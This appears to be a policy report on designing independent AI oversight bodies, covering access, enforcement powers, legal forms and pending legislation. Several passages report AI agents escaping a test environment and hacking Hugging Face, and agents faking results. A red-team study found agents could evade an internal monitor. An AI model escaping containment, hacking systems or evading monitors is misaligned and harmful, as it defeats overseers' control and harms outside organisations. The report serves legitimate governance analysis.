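# Building an independent body to oversee AI: powers, funding, technical staff and public trust

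## What an outside oversight body is, and which ones exist

An AI oversight body is an institution outside the companies that build AI. Its staff examine those companies' systems or conduct, then report what they find, set rules or enforce rules. Britain and the United States announced the first government bodies of this kind in late 2023, as institutes for testing and research. Non-profit groups do similar work by agreement with the companies, and the European Union has given its AI office legal powers. In 2026 AI systems under test broke into the computers of outside organisations, and proposals for stronger bodies followed in the United States and Australia. Whoever founds such a body has to decide what it may do and who controls it, fund it, hire people who could earn far more in industry, and persuade the public to accept it.

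### Models, developers and tests

Oversight bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. The companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called developers. There is no agreed threshold for the frontier, and where it is set determines which developers face scrutiny. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that Meta and many makers of open-source models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments under Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's plan for an industry standards body.

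An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. ExploitGym, for example, measures hacking skill with 898 tasks, each of which requires the model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Until July 2026, these included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). To evaluate behaviour, testers might check whether the model cheats when it cannot find the answer. To test safeguards, they try to talk it into giving help that it ought to refuse.

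An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. The auditor examines the company as well as the model, checking whether staff ran the tests they promised, who saw the results, and what happened next. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The same companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no standards to audit against for the first month, and will then have each company's internal standards. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

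How much an evaluator or auditor can learn depends on its access to the model, versions of the model without safeguards, and the company's internal documents, staff and computing systems. How much people should trust the findings depends partly on the evaluator's or auditor's independence, meaning its freedom to reach and publish them without control by the companies or the government of the day.

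### Four different jobs

AI oversight involves researching risks, setting standards, checking compliance and enforcing rules. In food safety, for example, a microbiologist finds out which bacteria make people ill, a committee sets the permitted level, an inspector swabs the kitchen, and an official with legal powers closes it. Public debate often confuses these tasks, so when a government announces a "safety institute", people may wrongly think that somebody now has the power to stop a dangerous model.

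Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body whose staff test leading models before and after release, study how far the models could help with cyber attacks or escape human control, and tell ministers what they find. If they find that a model's safeguards fail, they can tell the developer but cannot order it to fix them.

Setting standards means turning such knowledge into requirements that a company can meet or miss. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says standards can put regulation into practice, give industry clear guidelines and supply a common baseline for evaluations. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to write a framework for frontier AI by consensus (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The framework has a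 gap to fill, because existing international standards are often abstract, were written for other technology and change too slowly to keep up, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (October 2025).

An oversight body needs access and an existing standard to check compliance, and legal authority to enforce it. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes giving all four jobs to one new American agency. He suggests that the commission might have to report on risks within 90 days of its creation. It would also have authority to make rules, investigate companies, require regular disclosures from them, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. He leaves open whether it should also license models.

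### Why developers' own testing is thought insufficient

Developers already run evaluations, often with more staff and computing power than any outsider has, but their incentives are a concern. A developer that holds back a model loses sales and gives rivals an advantage, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one more month of testing would cost a developer $100 million and cut the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $50 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $5 billion. The extra month is then worth $500 million to society (1% of $50 billion), five times its cost, but only $50 million to the developer (1% of $5 billion), half its cost. A developer that considered only its own finances would release the model now.

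Lawsuits could narrow the gap. In the same example, a developer that expected to pay more than $10 billion after an accident would find the month of testing worthwhile. Companies face claims, but nobody knows how large they will be. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors of unpredictable legal claims and said it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. He also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that a race between developers drives unsafe decisions and that the American public bears the consequences.

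In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. Agents, which are running copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents took part and that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruders had touched its data. OpenAI's staff did not discover until 20 July that the intruders were their own agents. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet against the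 rules, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what that meant.

After the break-in, Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and tightened the security of its test environment, which it expects to slow its research. It did this after the break-in had become public. Before a break-in, a developer deciding how much security to put in place has a stronger reason to consider its own delays than another company's repairs.

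Outsiders also have trouble checking what developers tell them. OpenAI invited researchers from two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the July attack, and the terms give a fair idea of what access by invitation allows. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they reported that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their remit also excluded the missed signs in May, the days in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. They did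 not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. On those matters the public has the company's account, which OpenAI says outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate.

Anthropic and Meta reported similar accidents in the following weeks, saying their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance*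 (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and technology, asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

This doesn't prove that an outside body would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff missed it for a week despite having full access to their systems, and visiting inspectors would probably have missed it too. But a body with legal powers could have demanded working alarms before the test and a prompt report after it.

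### The case against a new body

Opponents of an independent body can point to existing regulators. Medicines agencies, aviation authorities and financial supervisors know their fields, and they can judge an AI system by what it does in a hospital, a cockpit or a bank. Law enforcement already handles criminal misuse. Duball reported that when President Trump announced the companies' safety commitments in September 2026, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies to deal with bad actors. Trump also doubted that outsiders could do much with such complex models.

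The argument is stronger for AI in use than for AI in the laboratory. The July attack came out of a test, before any hospital or bank was involved, and the courts became involved only afterwards, when OpenAI faced a class action. Australia first tried something close to what these opponents recommend. In November 2025 its government announced a safety institute that would serve as a technical hub alongside existing regulators, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*. An OpenAI agent later gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health insurance statistics. A year after announcing the institute, the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, with legislation expected in early 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. One government's change of policy is weak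 evidence that the new regulator will work, but it suggests that sector regulators and a technical hub left a gap.

Delay is a more serious worry. A model that could help find a drug or repair faulty software can do neither while it waits for approval. If a developer replaces its leading model every six months, a two-month review takes up a third of each model's time as the leading model. Review is also harder on small companies, which may not be able to afford a compliance department as large ones can. 李 reported fears that even the industry's own planned body would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

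Another danger is locking in bad rules early. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological change had helped to make the AI principles of a congressional task force, published in December 2024, "obsolete". *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the whole scheme lapse after nine years unless Congress renews it. But nine years is a long time in this field, and the plan would never let standards fall below a level already set. A needlessly strict requirement would therefore stay until Congress stepped in or the scheme lapsed. Sunstein's proposal would instead guard against bad rules through judicial review and perhaps a general duty to weigh costs against benefits.

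These two objections apply mainly to standards and enforcement. A body that researches risks and checks companies' claims causes little delay and sets no rules. It faces a different complaint, that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution to answer public worry, whether or not it solves the problem. 李 attributes this complaint to someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group.

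### Bodies that exist or are planned

Most existing bodies depend on the developers' consent. AISI, which belongs to the British government, gets models before release by collaborating with the companies. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is a centre in the Commerce Department. It is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with a September 2026 order in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for national security risks, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Three draft bills would set up a regulator in the same department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford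 (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They think the Trump administration already runs something like a licensing system in practice.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine the companies that provide them. The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

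METR, a non-profit founded by Beth Barnes, works by agreement with developers. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce these standards.

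| Body | Who created it | Can it compel access? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government | No, developers give access voluntarily | No |
| CAISI | US government, in the Commerce Department | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | No power of its own |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, through the Commission's powers under the AI Act | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict a model in the EU market |
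| Non-profit evaluators such as METR | Private founders | No, access is by agreement | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not settled | Not settled |

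## Setting its tasks, powers and access

The founders of an oversight body must decide which of the four jobs it will do, what it may see and what it may order. Each choice limits the others. Inspectors who must check that a developer ran its promised tests need the developer's records, and officials who may halt a release need access to the model beforehand.

### Choosing the jobs

Research is the easiest job to begin with, because a government can start it without a new law. Britain did so in 2023. Three years later a committee of MPs published a list of what was still missing. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs identify ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

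- no definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent check of developers' safety claims
- too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside the company before release
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
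- weak liability and redress
- weak protection for whistleblowers

An oversight body could fill only some of these gaps. Parliament itself would have to write the law on liability and whistleblowers, and the committee holds that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. The missing thresholds already matter to researchers. Suppose AISI found that a model raised a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 5% to 8%. Without a threshold, the developer could call 8% acceptable and a minister could call it alarming without either breaking a rule.

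The MPs also point out that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco without the company's consent or American help.

Others in Parliament have also pressed for more than research. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth", covering the whole AI supply chain. The government has not committed itself. In a letter of 23 September, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

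American states began by imposing duties on AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws give officials documents, but someone still has to check whether they are accurate.

A founder can choose among the jobs based on the decision that a finding is meant to inform. If a health minister wants to know whether to warn hospitals about a model's hacking skills, research is enough. If the government wants to keep the model off the market until the developer repairs it, somebody must also set a standard, check the model against it and have the authority to block the model.

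### What the body may see

Evaluators who work through the public interface use a model as its customers do. They learn how the finished product behaves and how often its safeguards fail on the requests they try, but they need many tries to show that failures are rare. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 tries without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, ten million similar requests would produce 100,000 failures. People who want harmful help also search for wording that works and share it, so they may get past the safeguards much more often than the average tester.

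Public testing requires little security. Evaluators should use ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify as theirs, and should keep any working attack private until the developer has fixed the fault.

Early access means evaluators get the model before the public does, and how long before matters because developers need time to act on the findings. If a developer hands over a model ten working days before launch and the evaluators find a serious fault on the ninth, the developer has one day to repair it or must postpone the launch. The model may also change after the test, so a mandate has to state which changes require a new test. An early version of the FRONTIER Act, an American bill from July 2026, left it to a Commerce Department official to define "substantial modification", as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains.

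Early access usually means access before release, which does not cover the company's own use of the model. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a review in the last weeks before a launch would have come too late.

Evaluators with early access hold commercial secrets. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Someone who knows weeks ahead that the company's next model is disappointing could profit by selling the shares. The body therefore needs both secure computers and rules against trading.

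Versions without safeguards let evaluators separate what a model cannot do from what it refuses to do. In a hypothetical test of 200 hacking tasks, the public version refuses 150, tries 50 and completes 12, which makes it seem weak at hacking. A version with the refusals removed tries all 200 and completes 70. The second figure is a better guide to what a criminal could do after stealing the model or getting round its safeguards. The gap between 12 and 70 also indicates how much the safeguards are holding back.

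These versions are dangerous to keep. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July were running with reduced safeguards. An oversight body that runs such tests on its own machines needs containment at least as good as the developer's. It can run the tests on the developer's machines instead, but the developer may then see the questions and could train later models on them.

Evaluators who can read internal documents and interview staff can audit the company as well as test its model. An outsider could not have learned from testing that one of OpenAI's teams had noticed a warning sign in late May. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let auditors of the very largest developers examine the company's full operations and records, with a report to the company and the government every six months. For a wider group of large developers,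 the auditor would only have certified that the company was following its own published plan.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) gives an example of deep access. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor agents working inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also learned that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Testers using only the public interface could not have discovered either fact, because customers don't interact with the monitoring system.

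Visitors given this kind of access need careful vetting, because someone who can read how a company catches misbehaving agents could also tell others how to evade the checks. Staff who talk to the visitors need protection, because an engineer who expects to be fired for describing a fault probably won't tell anyone about it.

The deepest access puts evaluators inside the company full time, where they can watch plans change and ask about small warning signs the same day. A six-day visit, the length of METR and Redwood's earlier inquiry into the July attack, covers about 2% of a working year. If reports come every six months, a fault that appears the day after one report can go unreported for half a year. Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of another American bill, calls independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and wants a law to require them (Schiff, 2026,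 *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

Resident evaluators need the same background checks as the company's most trusted staff, and strict limits on what they can take out of the building. They also socialise with the people they inspect, which may make them more lenient over the years.

### What the body may order

Even a body with full access needs legal authority to issue orders. The mildest order is a demand for information. Beyond that, a regulator might require a fix, impose a fine, suspend a model, or refuse permission to release one.

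Fines work only if they exceed the cost of complying. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $100 million. Thirty days of a single violation would cost it at most $30 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip the testing and pay the fine. European fines can be much larger. The maximum is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

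A power to stop a release can take two forms, which differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under licensing, the developer may not release a model until the regulator approves it. Under a power to intervene, the developer may release it unless the regulator shows cause to object. Suppose developers finish 20 models, and tests clear 15 but leave five in doubt, including the only dangerous one. A licensing body that refuses doubtful cases would hold back all five, delaying four harmless models. A body that must prove danger before it acts would allow the release of all five.

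The wording of a legal threshold can make a power almost unusable. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had shown members of Congress a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The July break-in would meet the condition about the cause, but officials would still have to show in advance that another such attack was imminent and could do harm on that scale.

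Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A threshold that requires proof of an imminent disaster leaves little time to prevent it. A high threshold does make it harder for ministers to block a model to punish a company they dislike, and Hashim and two colleagues themselves describe the present American executive as capricious, but courts can guard against that too.

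Developers must also be able to carry out an order to stop. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). That works for a model on the developer's own computers. But anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them, so a body that wants control over such models needs it before they are released.

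### Whether researchers should also enforce

AISI can ask developers for early access to their models partly because it cannot punish them. The British MPs credit its work to this voluntary cooperation and to its access to talented staff, and want the government to protect both. If AISI could fine developers, they might send lawyers to its meetings instead of engineers, which is a reason to give enforcement to a separate regulator.

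The same MPs argue against relying on goodwill because a developer that cooperates by choice may still withhold a new model until its release, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when a public safety assessment differs from its own. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, an earlier committee found that by 2024 the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the international summit of November 2023. The institute could not fine anyone then either, so staying out of enforcement had not secured its access.

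There is little direct evidence on how enforcement affects cooperation in AI. The nearest case is the EU AI Office, which studies models and helps to police them, but its enforcement powers are only a few months old. In an older case from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. The agency could also take away pilots' licences, and within a year it handed the collection of reports to the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots. That arrangement is still in place.

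The comparison with aviation supports separation for confidential reports. But only the people in the cockpit know about a pilot's near miss, whereas the law can require an AI company to hand over models, records and test results even if it is unwilling to cooperate. Goodwill helps the body learn things it did not know to ask about, such as an engineer noticing that the logs look odd.

Separation also has drawbacks. Two bodies would compete for the same few specialists, and a regulator without its own testers would have to rely on other people's findings. A warning from the researchers could also fail to reach the people able to act on it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft addresses this last problem in its own scheme by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

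The best arrangement is probably to separate testing from enforcement within a shared system. The law would give researchers a right to access the models, so a company could not stop their testing during a dispute over a fine. A separate regulator would decide on penalties and could have the researchers run tests for it. The researchers would have to report signs of serious danger to the regulator but could keep less serious information confidential. Companies would still tell them less than they would tell a body with no link to enforcement, but access that a company cannot withdraw seems worth that loss.

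### The proposals compared

The three bills in Congress proposing a regulator in the Commerce Department are all new or newly revised. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared the same week, and Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act in November. California's proposals come from a report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned and published on 18 November.

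| Scheme | Who tests | When | Can it block a release? | When powers begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal use and before release | Yes, the Commerce Secretary can | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | Yes, release requires approval | Only if Congress passes it |
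| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Every six months for the largest developers in the July version | Yes, if the government finds a model dangerous | Only if Congress passes it |
| California's November proposals | Independent monitors in the labs | During the labs' work | Emergency shutdown orders | Only after new state laws |
| EU AI Office | The Office, on the Commission's behalf | When the Commission opens an evaluation | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or remove a model | 2 August 2026 |

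Independent verification organisations are private auditors licensed by the government. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills in which the government does the testing itself. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as one to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding for developers because it has no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor could find a company's precautions poor without finding that it had broken a national standard.

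None of the three would override stronger state laws. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It could conflict with some of California's plans.

California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature from January to carry out the November report, and lawmakers introduced bills on the first day of the new session in December. Some lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

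Beyond overseeing single models, several of these plans would control how fast a developer may advance. They are a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human help. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and demand a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The California report proposes letting the state cap self-improvement.

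One of the December bills, SB 27, shows how a cap might work. From 1 April 2027 it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research. After each change to a model, a developer would also have to wait before using it to automate research on the next one. In the meantime, the developer could train, test and sell the model, or use it for safety and security. The bill covers developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who favour the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, describe these details in *Analyzing SB 27*.

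Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar delay in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei's plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

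The plan asks for more than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating a month earlier, which covered the release and use of models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Wariness is reasonable when a leading company designs its own regulation. But making companies wait before using their strongest models would most restrict the companies whose models are strongest, including Anthropic.

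Enforcing rules of this kind requires the deepest access. Nobody outside a company can tell from its public product how much computing power went into research, or whether an unreleased model wrote the code for its successor. To check a cap, inspectors would need to know the company's total computing capacity and see a record of every large job. They would also have to check a sample of the jobs, because a developer near its limit has a reason to label a research run as customer service.

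### Europe's first cases

The Commission is now testing its legal powers on two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It has asked them for more information about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also wants to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December.

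The Commission may have difficulty using its enforcement powers in this case because the July attack peaked about three weeks before they took effect. The agents also escaped during model tests, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the EU may lack power over the kind of accident that prompted the inquiry.

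An information request is also a limited power, because the companies write the answers and an official with no access to their systems can check them only for consistency. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, as Uuk reports. The cases will be a better test of the AI Office once it asks for something that a company does not want to hand over.

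### Signs of a weak mandate

The clearest sign of a weak mandate is that the body has to ask for access again for each model. A developer that releases four models a year has four chances to refuse access or offer less time than before. Evaluators know this when they write their reports, and it may make them less critical. Non-disclosure terms make the problem worse if they let the company decide which findings are published. Some secrecy is reasonable, such as OpenAI's right to remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the July attack. A strong mandate would let a company protect its trade secrets but give it no say over the conclusions.

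A secret standard is another bad sign. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the US government has a framework for judging which frontier models companies may release, and that almost no outsiders know what is in it. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the policy under freedom of information law and sued. It received 132 pages, which Marcus says revealed very little. When a model is cleared under such a framework, the public knows that officials approved it but can't tell what standard it met.

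Founders should also consider how firmly the law establishes the body. The July version of the FRONTIER Act made a new Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for writing the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, licensing the auditors, policing their conflicts of interest and deciding when they must lose their licences. The bill created that office in a single line of its definitions, which provided for the Commerce Secretary to appoint its head. An official with so little legal protection would be easy to overrule or leave without staff.

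Who picks the evaluator also matters, because an assessor who may lose the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

The body's founders can test a draft mandate against the events of 2026 before the vote. OpenAI's team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked in mid-July. For each of the six or seven weeks in between, the founders can write down what the body would have known, whom it could have questioned and what it could have ordered. The mandate needs more work if the body would have learned of the attack from news reports.

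## Choosing its legal form and protecting its independence

An oversight body can lose its independence to the companies it oversees or to the government that set it up. How easily this happens depends partly on its legal form, which determines who appoints its leaders, who can dismiss them and who can overturn their decisions.

### Five legal forms

| Form | Who appoints its leaders | Who can dismiss them | Who can overrule it | How it answers to the public |
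|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry (AISI, CAISI) | Ministers or senior officials | The same people | The minister | Through the minister, whom the legislature can question |
| Regulator with its own statute | Usually ministers, or in the US the president with the Senate's consent | Ministers on grounds listed in law, or in the US usually the president at will | Courts, and the legislature by passing a new law | Hearings and reports to the legislature |
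| Self-regulatory organisation under a public regulator (FINRA) | Member companies and its own board | Its board, and the public regulator in cases of misconduct | The public regulator, then the courts | Indirectly, through the public regulator |
| Licensed independent verification organisations | Their private owners | Their owners, though the government can withdraw the licence | The agency that licenses them | Indirectly, through that agency |
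| Auditors hired by developers | The developer chooses the firm | The developer can end the contract | The developer can ignore the findings | Only if somebody publishes the results |

A unit inside a ministry is the quickest form to set up, and ministers can change it just as quickly. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its work. It did so without passing a law, so Parliament could question ministers about the change but had no vote on it. The EU AI Office is similarly placed inside the European Commission. Members of the European Parliament who thought the Office too lenient could not remove its head and could only dismiss the whole Commission, which takes a two-thirds majority.

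A legislature must pass an act to create a regulator with its own statute, and another to change the regulator's powers later. The statute can also restrict the dismissal of the regulator's leaders. British ministers appoint the chair of Ofcom, the communications regulator, but can remove the chair only on grounds listed in law, such as misbehaviour or a conflict of interest. In the United States, a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 removed most protections of this kind.

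A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs and pays for, usually under a public regulator that approves its rules and hears appeals. It can draw on the industry's knowledge and money, but its members have an interest in lenient rules.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would use independent verification organisations. The government would not run these organisations, but one that was too lenient could lose its licence.

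A developer that chooses its own auditor can keep hiring new ones until one passes it. Suppose its precautions are poor and each auditor has an 80% chance of noticing. The developer has a 20% chance of passing with one auditor. If it can quietly drop an auditor who objects and hire another, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The licensing agency could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself, or by requiring each auditor to file its result before the developer may hire another. Without licensing, nobody has the authority to impose either rule.

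### How FINRA works

Several heads of AI companies want a self-regulatory organisation, usually modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerages, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses people who sell securities, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Member firms fund it through fees based on their revenue, trading volume and number of licensed employees. American law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so firms cannot avoid the fees or rules by leaving.

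FINRA's board must have more public governors, who come from outside the industry, than industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms, and the board fills the public seats. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest shift and move the board away from public priorities. On a board of seven public and six industry members, one public member with a large investment in the industry would be enough to reverse the majority.

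The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. A brokerage that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. After a hearing, the SEC can also remove a FINRA governor who has abused the office.

In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body set up like FINRA might likewise have to wait for a government agency to confirm an order blocking an AI model. That could take too long in an emergency, so the public regulator would need its own emergency power.

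FINRA's critics say it is too soft. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label risky firms "restricted" to warn investors, but in the first year it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed public records of complaints and past violations and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

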